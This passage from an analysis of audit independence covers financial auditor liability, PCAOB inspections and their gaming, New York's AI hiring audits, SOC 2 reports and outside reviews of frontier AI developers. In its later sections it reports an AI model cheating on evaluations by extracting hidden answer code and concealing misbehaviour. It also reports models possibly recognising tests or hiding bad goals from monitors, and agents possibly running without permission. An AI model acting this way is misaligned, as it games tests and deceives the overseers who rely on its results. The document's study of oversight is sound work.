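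Auditors in the United States have paid less than these fears suggest. From 2002 to 2015, they earned about $179 billion in audit fees and paid about $1.9 billion, or about 1% of those fees, to settle the class actions that Honigsberg and colleagues could trace. EY survived the largest settlement, which was $335 million over the travel and property company Cendant. These figures leave out legal fees and other kinds of lawsuit. The Center for Audit Quality estimated in 2008 that lawsuits cost audit firms about 15% of their revenue. Andersen's collapse is weaker evidence for limiting damages, because its clients left when prosecutors charged it with a crime, before any court had decided what it owed investors.

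### Which form of liability works best

The evidence favours making audit firms liable for negligence to the readers they know will rely on their reports. State comparisons give fairly strong evidence that this liability makes auditors warn more often, and the studies of the 1995 act and *Stoneridge* support the same conclusion. Evidence that it makes opinions more accurate is weaker, because researchers have mostly counted warnings without checking how many were unnecessary. A duty to known readers would also answer Cardozo's objection, since the auditor could estimate its potential liability before signing. Lawmakers would have to create such a duty for AI audits, and the Illinois act does not provide for private suits.

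The evidence doesn't settle how courts should divide the damages, because no study here separates the effect of moving to proportionate liability from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Proportionate liability is fairer to a careless auditor and less likely to destroy a large firm, but it can weaken deterrence, as a cap does. In the worked example, an auditor who owed only 10% of the $100 million loss would find it cheaper to ignore the standard. The 1995 act keeps full liability for auditors who knowingly break the law, which is easier to defend than a low cap for everyone. Requiring auditors to hold enough capital or insurance would also help, especially for small firms.

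Making clients more liable may also improve audits. Between 2000 and 2015, some states rejected a rule that had limited auditors' ability to blame a client's negligence. *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hyun Jong Park and colleagues, Temple University) found that clients in those states then paid higher audit fees and restated their accounts less often. They may have bought better audits because they had more to lose if an audit failed.

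*Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* (Chen, Moul and Reffett, 2025) found that the risk of a lawsuit improved audits less when auditors also faced greater pressure from the regulator's inspectors. Unlike courts, which usually see only the audits of companies that have already failed, inspectors can examine an audit before anyone has lost money.

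## Evidence on public inspection of auditors

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, and made inspection its main job. A levy on listed companies and stockbrokers pays for most of its work, so audit firms neither choose nor pay their inspectors.

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and usually at least once every three years if it audits fewer. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the process. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, then concentrate on the hardest parts of each. The firm has no say in the choice. The inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which record what they tested and found, and interview the people who did the work. If they still suspect a fault after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in writing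 and let the firm reply.

The PCAOB puts the most serious faults in Part I.A of a public report, which covers audits where it believes the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. Part I.B covers other breaches of the auditing rules, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on independence. The report identifies each client by a letter instead of a name, so an investor can learn that a firm did a poor audit of "Issuer A" but not whether she owns shares in it.

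Part II covers weaknesses in how the firm controls the quality of its audits. The law keeps these criticisms private for 12 months, and the PCAOB publishes them only if the firm fails to fix them in that time. On 1 September 2026, for example, the PCAOB added such criticisms to two earlier reports. The delay gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but investors in the firms' clients may never learn that the problems existed.

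Inspection makes hiding a problem riskier for the auditor. In the earlier example, the auditor had a 5% chance of getting caught, and the loss if caught had to exceed $12.3 million to keep the auditor honest. If inspectors examine a quarter of risky audits and spot half of the hidden problems in them, the chance rises to about 17% and the loss needed falls to $3.6 million. The real effect could be smaller, because a finding about an unnamed client usually costs a firm less than a public scandal.

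Inspectors see the auditor's files and the client's public reports, but have no direct access to the client's managers or books. Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, an inspection does not repeat the auditor's measurements. Inspectors could notice that an auditor had never asked a bank to confirm a balance, as happened at Wirecard, but a forged letter that fooled the auditor might fool them too.

### What the deficiency rates mean

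In 2025, PCAOB inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The rate was 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The PCAOB inspects the auditors of brokerage firms separately, and Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025 had faults.

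None of these figures is an error rate for all audits, because the inspected audits are not a representative sample (Center for Audit Quality, *Guide to PCAOB Inspections*, 2021). Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits a year, and that 30% of the 200 risky ones and 5% of the other 800 are deficient. Its true deficiency rate is 10%. If inspectors examine 48 risky audits and 16 ordinary ones, they should find a rate of about 24%. If they examine 32 of each the following year, they should find 17.5%, even though the firm's work has not improved. The PCAOB could give readers a more useful figure by publishing a separate rate for the audits it picks at random.

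An auditor can also reach the right opinion without enough evidence. According to NACD, the American association of company directors, inspectors found 31% of 4,668 audits deficient, yet inspections have confirmed 99% of the largest firms' opinions since 2009. "Confirmed" overstates this, because the PCAOB says it often can't tell from the auditor's files whether the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also don't look for every fault, so an audit without a finding may still be flawed.

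George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the 2025 figures suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he estimates that the recent trend would have produced a rate of 14–17%, not 8%. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, and he puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. Inspectors may instead have picked a less risky set of audits.

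Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication. The previous year's reports on the Big Four all had the same date, but the 2026 reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. The different dates might mean that some firms challenged their drafts. Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the process is confidential. He suggests that the audit committees of the Big Four's clients ask their auditors which findings in the draft were missing from the final report.

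Some of the improvement is probably real. In September 2025, months before the new board members took office, the PCAOB's acting chair said early inspections had already found fewer serious deficiencies than in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton also make it less likely that inspectors became more lenient with all firms, though Kramer's concern is about favours to the largest ones.

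### From peer review to public inspection

Before the PCAOB existed, American audit firms reviewed each other. According to *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019), the profession funded these reviews, even the largest firms were reviewed only once every three years, and critics complained of weak enforcement. A reviewer might also have hesitated to embarrass a firm that could later review it.

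Peer reviewers were practising auditors, and some critics think the PCAOB gave up expertise to gain independence. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors from public oversight bodies in 20 countries. Most thought they had more authority than peer reviewers and worked in a culture better suited to finding faults. They were judging their own employers, so their view is not strong evidence.

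Gipper and colleagues tested whether investors trusted company accounts more after the change. They measured how far share prices moved when a company's profit differed from analysts' forecasts. Investors who trust the figures should react more strongly to the same surprise. The researchers then calculated:

effect of inspection = change in reaction for clients of inspected auditors − change in reaction for clients of other auditors

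The PCAOB began limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and full inspections of all large American audit firms in 2004. Investors' reactions to the profits of 4,289 companies with American auditors grew by almost 20% relative to a comparison group of 579 foreign companies, which were listed in the United States but had foreign auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. If a given profit surprise used to move a share price by 1%, it would now move it by nearly 1.2%.

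The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many other rules at about the same time, and investors might have regained their trust anyway as the scandals faded. But the effect was stronger at companies exempt from the act's new audits of internal controls, and it was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients. Gipper and colleagues also studied small audit firms, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years. They compared clients of inspected firms with clients of firms still waiting, and again found stronger reactions after inspection. This test used only 1,338 yearly company records, but it overlapped little with the act's other changes.

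These results concern investors' trust, not the accuracy of the accounts. If inspections had reassured investors without improving audits, share prices could have looked the same, and clean opinions would have become more misleading. The study therefore needs support from evidence about the audits themselves.

### Whether audits improved

The PCAOB is also supposed to inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some governments have kept its inspectors out. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Those open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients had fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed before the PCAOB began inspecting.

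Countries that refuse foreign inspectors may differ from others in many ways, but the effects of a long-standing difference should have appeared in the earlier period too. Lamoreaux found the improvement in countries with and without their own audit regulator. Some of the extra going-concern opinions may have been false alarms from auditors protecting themselves, though that would not explain why profits looked less manipulated.

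PCAOB inspections also seem to help companies outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of the companies not listed in the United States improved after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection.

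All auditors of American listed companies face inspection, so researchers cannot compare them with uninspected firms. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, instead compared firms by how badly they did in inspections. The PCAOB and the SEC had worried that auditors were missing material weaknesses in their clients' internal controls, and from 2010 inspectors concentrated on this part of the audit. DeFond and Lennox examined 13,933 opinions on internal controls for 2010–2013, of which 409 were adverse, and tested whether firms changed their behaviour after critical inspection reports.

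Audit firms gave more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised more of their control audits. As the share of audits criticised rose from 2.7% to 38.5%, a client's estimated chance of receiving an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. Criticism of other parts of the audit had no such effect.

Firms that had received criticism were more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts for the same year turned out to be wrong. This suggests that nervous auditors were not simply giving more adverse opinions whether or not clients deserved them. Audit fees also rose at the annually inspected firms, which suggests that those firms did more work. Audit offices tend to lose clients when they give adverse opinions, so inspections seem to have overcome some of the commercial pressure to be lenient.

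Aobdia had data that most researchers never see. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, the PCAOB gave him its inspection data for 2003–2013, which named the clients, as well as the hours that the eight largest firms worked on audits from 2008 to 2013. In *The impact of the PCAOB individual engagement inspection process*, he found that after inspectors judged a client's audit deficient, auditors put more effort into auditing that client and into uninspected audits by the same office or partner.

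The clients in these cases became more likely to change auditor. Some may have lost confidence in the auditor, while others may have disliked the stricter audits that followed. However, few companies seem to choose an auditor by its inspection results. DeFond and Lennox cite a 2010 study by Lennox and Pittman, which found that American audit firms did not lose significant market share after unfavourable reports.

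Publishing the findings still seems to matter to auditors. In Hanlon and Shroff's survey, 80% of inspectors agreed that auditors respond to inspections because they don't want criticism in the report, and 74% agreed that auditors respond to avoid penalties. According to a summary in Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors*, *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (2026), a worldwide study co-written by Ann Vanstraelen, found that audits improved after countries set up public oversight bodies. It also found some evidence that the improvement came partly from disclosing findings and enforcing the rules. Most countries nevertheless forbid their inspectors to publish findings about individual firms.

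### Auditing for the inspector

Auditors who expect an inspection may work to satisfy the inspector instead of looking for errors in the accounts. In Hanlon and Shroff's survey, 86% of inspectors said auditors frequently respond to criticism by documenting more, while 64% said auditors frequently respond by testing more. Better records can expose gaps in an audit, but an auditor can also add records without learning anything new about the client.

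For *PCAOB Inspections*, Westermann and colleagues (2019) gathered auditors' views through 55 surveys and 20 interviews. Hanlon and Shroff quote their conclusion that inspections had led firms to adopt "impression management strategies" and "functionally stupid" practices. Auditors have a reason to complain about inspections, just as inspectors have a reason to praise them. Aobdia's figures on effort can't settle the dispute because they count time spent tidying the file the same as time spent testing.

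Predictable inspections also let auditors save their best work for the audits that someone will check. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, studied the checks that audit firms run on their own teams. Teams could often predict which audits the firm would check and worked harder on those. They returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating but worked harder on the client's later audits after a bad one.

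Some auditors go further and alter their files. Only 8% of the inspectors in Hanlon and Shroff's survey said auditors never "fix" closed files before an inspection, and 48% said it was rare. A third said auditors never improperly obtain confidential information about upcoming inspections, and another 48% said this was rare.

The best-known leak was at KPMG. In a 2019 settlement with the SEC, the firm admitted that senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. Staff then reviewed and revised the working papers for some of those audits after the firm had signed its opinions. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating in staff training exams.

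A firm that knows which audits will be inspected can improve those files and neglect its other audits, so its deficiency rate falls even if its audits are no better. Hanlon and Shroff found that inspections improved audits less where inspectors thought that firms obtained this information. It is therefore essential to keep the selection secret and to limit inspectors' moves to the firms they inspect.

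### The PCAOB and its British counterpart in 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC later replaced all but one of the board's members.

Enforcement had already weakened by then. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). It also cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million and board members' pay by about half (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes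 investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

As of late 2026, the PCAOB still inspects audit firms and publishes the results. In November it took away the registration of 97 firms, the largest such group in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*), and reorganised its enforcement division into five units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). But audit firms may now expect more sympathy. In a July 2026 memo quoted by Kramer, the law firm King & Spalding told them that "there has never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

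The strongest American studies use inspections from 2003 to 2013. They are good evidence for inspection by a regulator that was expanding and willing to criticise large firms, but they are much less informative about a smaller PCAOB whose leaders want lighter regulation.

After Carillion collapsed, a 2018 review by Sir John Kingman recommended replacing Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, with a new body that had clearer legal powers, later named the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. Successive governments supported the idea, but ministers abandoned it along with other reforms in January 2026. The FRC therefore still inspects the audits of Britain's largest companies.

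### Compared with other remedies

For audits of listed companies, the evidence for public inspection is stronger than the evidence for rotation, liability or limits on consulting. Lamoreaux compared auditors that inspectors could reach with auditors they could not, and Gipper and colleagues followed inspections as they spread from one group of firms to the next. Studies using share prices, audit hours, audit opinions and signs of manipulated profits all favour inspection, so a flaw in one measure is unlikely to explain the results.

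Liability for negligence ranks next because comparisons between American states show that it leads auditors to issue more warnings, though not that the warnings are more accurate. The evidence on rotation and consulting fees is too mixed to rank either as highly.

The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence than any of the inspection studies, but it was about pollution audits. Nobody has run a similar experiment on the inspection of company audits, or measured how much accuracy inspection adds for its cost.

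Even with inspection, the client still hires and pays the auditor, so the pressure to be lenient returns if inspectors become less strict. AI auditors face the same pressure wherever developers choose and pay them, and no equivalent of the PCAOB inspects them.

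## How third-party AI audits have worked so far

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an outside audit before using AI to screen job applicants. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores or classifies candidates and largely determines the hiring decision. Employers must get a new audit every year, post a summary of it and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

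### What New York's bias audits measure

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects candidates of each sex, of each racial or ethnic group, and of combinations such as Black women. The auditor then compares each group with the one the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

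Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but New York's law sets no minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good candidates, since a tool that chose at random would score close to 1.

For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the law's early months and found posted audits from only 18, or about 5%. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an employer without a posted audit might have used no such tool, concluded that the law didn't apply, or ignored it. The 18 audits may also show better results than average, because an employer with a bad result had more reason to argue that its tool fell outside the law.

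New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city's consumer and worker protection department had missed. The department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department also handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

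### Security reports and the Delve allegations

Software companies often buy a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on their controls over matters such as security and privacy. Suppose a payroll company says it closes departing employees' accounts within a day. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether that control is well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether it worked over a period of months, for example by checking a sample of departures.

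The provider chooses and pays the accountant, then shows the report to customers who want to know whether their data will be safe. Chio, chief executive of the software company Coverbase, describes customers who relax once they have the report and investigate no further.

In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for these audits, of faking compliance. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the company produced false evidence and drafted conclusions that auditors approved without proper checks. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower also alleges that some conclusions were written before the audit period ended. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports produced this way.

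Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company runs an automation platform and does not conduct audits or issue reports. According to IANS Research, the response also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

Given Delve's defence, the central question is what work the auditors did themselves. A template does no harm if the auditor tests every claim in it. The allegation about timing should be the easiest to settle, because nobody can honestly conclude in March that a control worked until June. But a customer usually sees only the finished report, not the drafts or the auditor's working papers.

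Some leading AI developers also have SOC 2 reports. Brundage and colleagues consider ordinary security auditing mature, but find much less outside scrutiny of risks specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A sound SOC 2 report on the fictional developer Larkfield could therefore give customers good reason to trust the company with their data without being evidence that a spy couldn't copy its model L3.

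### What assessors of frontier models could see

At the end of 2025, most outside assessors of frontier models had the same access as an ordinary customer. They could send a model questions and read its answers, but they seldom saw how the developer had trained it or the results of the developer's internal tests. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors rarely had more than a few weeks for a test, and sometimes had only days. Developers could also, without telling the assessor, change a model during the test or replace it with a weaker version when their servers were busy.

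Developers publish a "system card" with most new models, but the cards commonly left out the methods of outside tests. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessors without naming them. The outside tests mostly measured what a model could do or how it tended to behave. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

Assessors depended on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, and developers also paid some of them. Specialist assessors had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Contracts were confidential and differed each time.

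Access improved in 2026, at least for METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of AI agents. In a pilot in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

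The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information and could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. METR disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR attributes some of these choices to needing good working relationships, and warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

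If companies have the right to withdraw from an assessment without public notice, the public record can be distorted even when every published report is honest. Suppose assessors examine ten companies and reach unfavourable conclusions about three. If two of those three withdraw, readers will see seven favourable reports out of eight, or 88%, when the true share is 70%. METR named all four companies in its pilot, so there is no sign that this happened there.

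### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues set out what an auditor would do at each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents, company statements | Undisclosed systems, or staff who don't follow the documents |
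| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, staff interviews, repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, a right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

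An auditor at the first level, AAL-1, might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release rules. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

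They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that some other industries would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. METR's four-company pilot went beyond AAL-1 in some ways, since it covered several internal models and asked about whole companies. But it lasted about a month, and much of its evidence came from the companies themselves.

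### Abstraction errors

An assessor can be right about the system it tested and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part as if it represented the whole.

Suppose the public version of L3 gives usable help with one in 10,000 requests about biological weapons. Larkfield also supplies a version without safety filters to a few research partners, and that version helps with one in 50. In a year, the public version receives 20,000 such requests and the partners' version receives 1,000:

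public version: 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 dangerous answers

partners' version: 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 dangerous answers

An auditor tests the public version, which handles 95% of the requests, and correctly reports that it almost never gives a dangerous answer. A reader who applies that finding to all 21,000 requests will expect about two dangerous answers a year. There will be 22, because the other 5% of requests produce about 90% of the dangerous answers.

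Brundage and colleagues call this kind of abstraction error "portfolio blindness" and describe three others. In "configuration drift", the company changes the system after the test, perhaps by loosening a filter or letting the model use a new tool. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination, as when someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks and spreads them across several accounts. Finally, a company that protects its public product well may still secure its model weights poorly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had tested.

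Financial auditors are partly protected against portfolio blindness because their opinion covers the whole company's accounts. An auditor who examined only the best-run subsidiary could not properly give a clean opinion on the group. No similar rule stops a developer or its customers from using a test of one model to draw conclusions about the developer's other models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

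The best-documented outside reviews of a frontier developer concern Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model will act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report to practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, and asked METR to comment on it publicly. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although they give it substantial free access to their models.

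METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the model had not been trained to hide its abilities. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

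METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one important answer. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text its monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

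Overall, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its published review lists three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to METR's list of assumptions. Anthropic also withheld technical details about training from the public report, which METR considered justified. Anthropic checked the review before publication and made no changes to it.

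The second review, published in March 2026, covered the newer Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, and thought the company could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

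METR also objected to Anthropic's evidence that the model's abilities were limited. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. At first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected that they might have felt pressure to do so.

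METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is a reasonable use of evidence, but an auditor assessing whether a model is safe to release would not have such evidence yet. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, although METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training.

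METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) takes these changes into account and still finds the support inadequate.

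In its review, METR judged the evidence and Anthropic's conclusion separately. Financial auditors who lack evidence can't give a clean opinion, even if they suspect that the accounts are right. METR's approach gives careful readers more information but is easier to misread. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been true, but it would have left out the assessment of the evidence, which was the most useful part of the review.

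### Familiar problems

Some weaknesses of financial auditing have already appeared in AI assessments. The company under review can influence what the public learns, and the assessor has reason to stay on good terms with it. METR has no fee to lose, but it needs access to future models, which could affect its judgment as quasi-rent affects an auditor's. Its funding makes it less dependent than an auditor who relies on fees. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026.

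AI developers have also had to correct earlier assurances, much as companies restate their accounts. In August 2026, Anthropic revised an earlier rating of its chemical and biological risk after disclosing a gap in its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. METR's earlier reviews covered sabotage and automated research, so they do not show whether an outside reviewer would have found the gap.

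There is no public evidence of two other feared problems: a frontier developer replacing a strict assessor with a lenient one, and an assessor changing a conclusion to keep its access. METR says that Anthropic's check before publication did not affect its conclusions or tone. Still, opinion shopping would be hard to detect while contracts are secret and most assessments are voluntary. Moore and colleagues' experiments are also a reason not to rely on assessors' own sense of their independence.

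Assessors have published unwelcome results. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

### New problems

Unlike a company's accounts, an AI model's behaviour may change if the model recognises a test. This was one of METR's main reasons for doubting Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6. Anthropic generated many of its test scenarios afresh to make them harder to recognise, but METR expected that the model could still tell they were artificial.

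A model can also cheat. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

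| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's review and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, although it said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

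Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because a company that notices this would probably notice worse misbehaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An assessor would need deep access to the developer's systems to tell whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour.

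### Too few cases to count

Researchers have hundreds of cases from which to estimate how often financial auditors fail to warn about bankruptcies. METR's *Updates* list only ten reviews or tests of particular developers' models, risk reports or monitoring between October 2025 and early November 2026, and all ten concern Anthropic or OpenAI. Even if all ten had reached the right conclusion, that would be weak evidence that the assessors were reliable. Assessors who were wrong a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right, assuming their mistakes were independent.

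It is also unknown how many of the ten were right. A bankruptcy eventually shows that a company was weak, and a back-check showed whether a Gujarat chimney was over the pollution limit. But if an assessor rates the risk of catastrophe "very low" and no catastrophe follows, the true risk could still have been one in a million or one in 50.

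## What the new AI audit laws require

In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, though its law leaves the auditor's methods and qualifications mostly open. California adopted laws that year that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Six AI companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of the year.

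### Hiring the auditor in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act requires annual audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

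Under Section 10(d), the developer hires an auditor every year and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflicts, such as a bonus for a favourable report. But an auditor that reports a serious breach can still lose the client the next year. The act doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. It also doesn't expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, although a court might treat a large consulting contract as a "financial interest", which the act doesn't define.

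A developer could also change auditors without the public noticing. It must publish an audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish and doesn't require the developer to disclose that it has dismissed one. Levi and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems, but a developer could also use unpublished trials to learn which auditor is the most lenient.

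The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, which cover how to gather evidence but not how to test an AI model. The act also doesn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Two auditors could therefore reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, and readers would have to compare the methods sections to find out.

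The auditor has a right to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct tests of models, so an auditor might have to argue for both. METR wanted several interviews for its first review of Anthropic but conducted only one.

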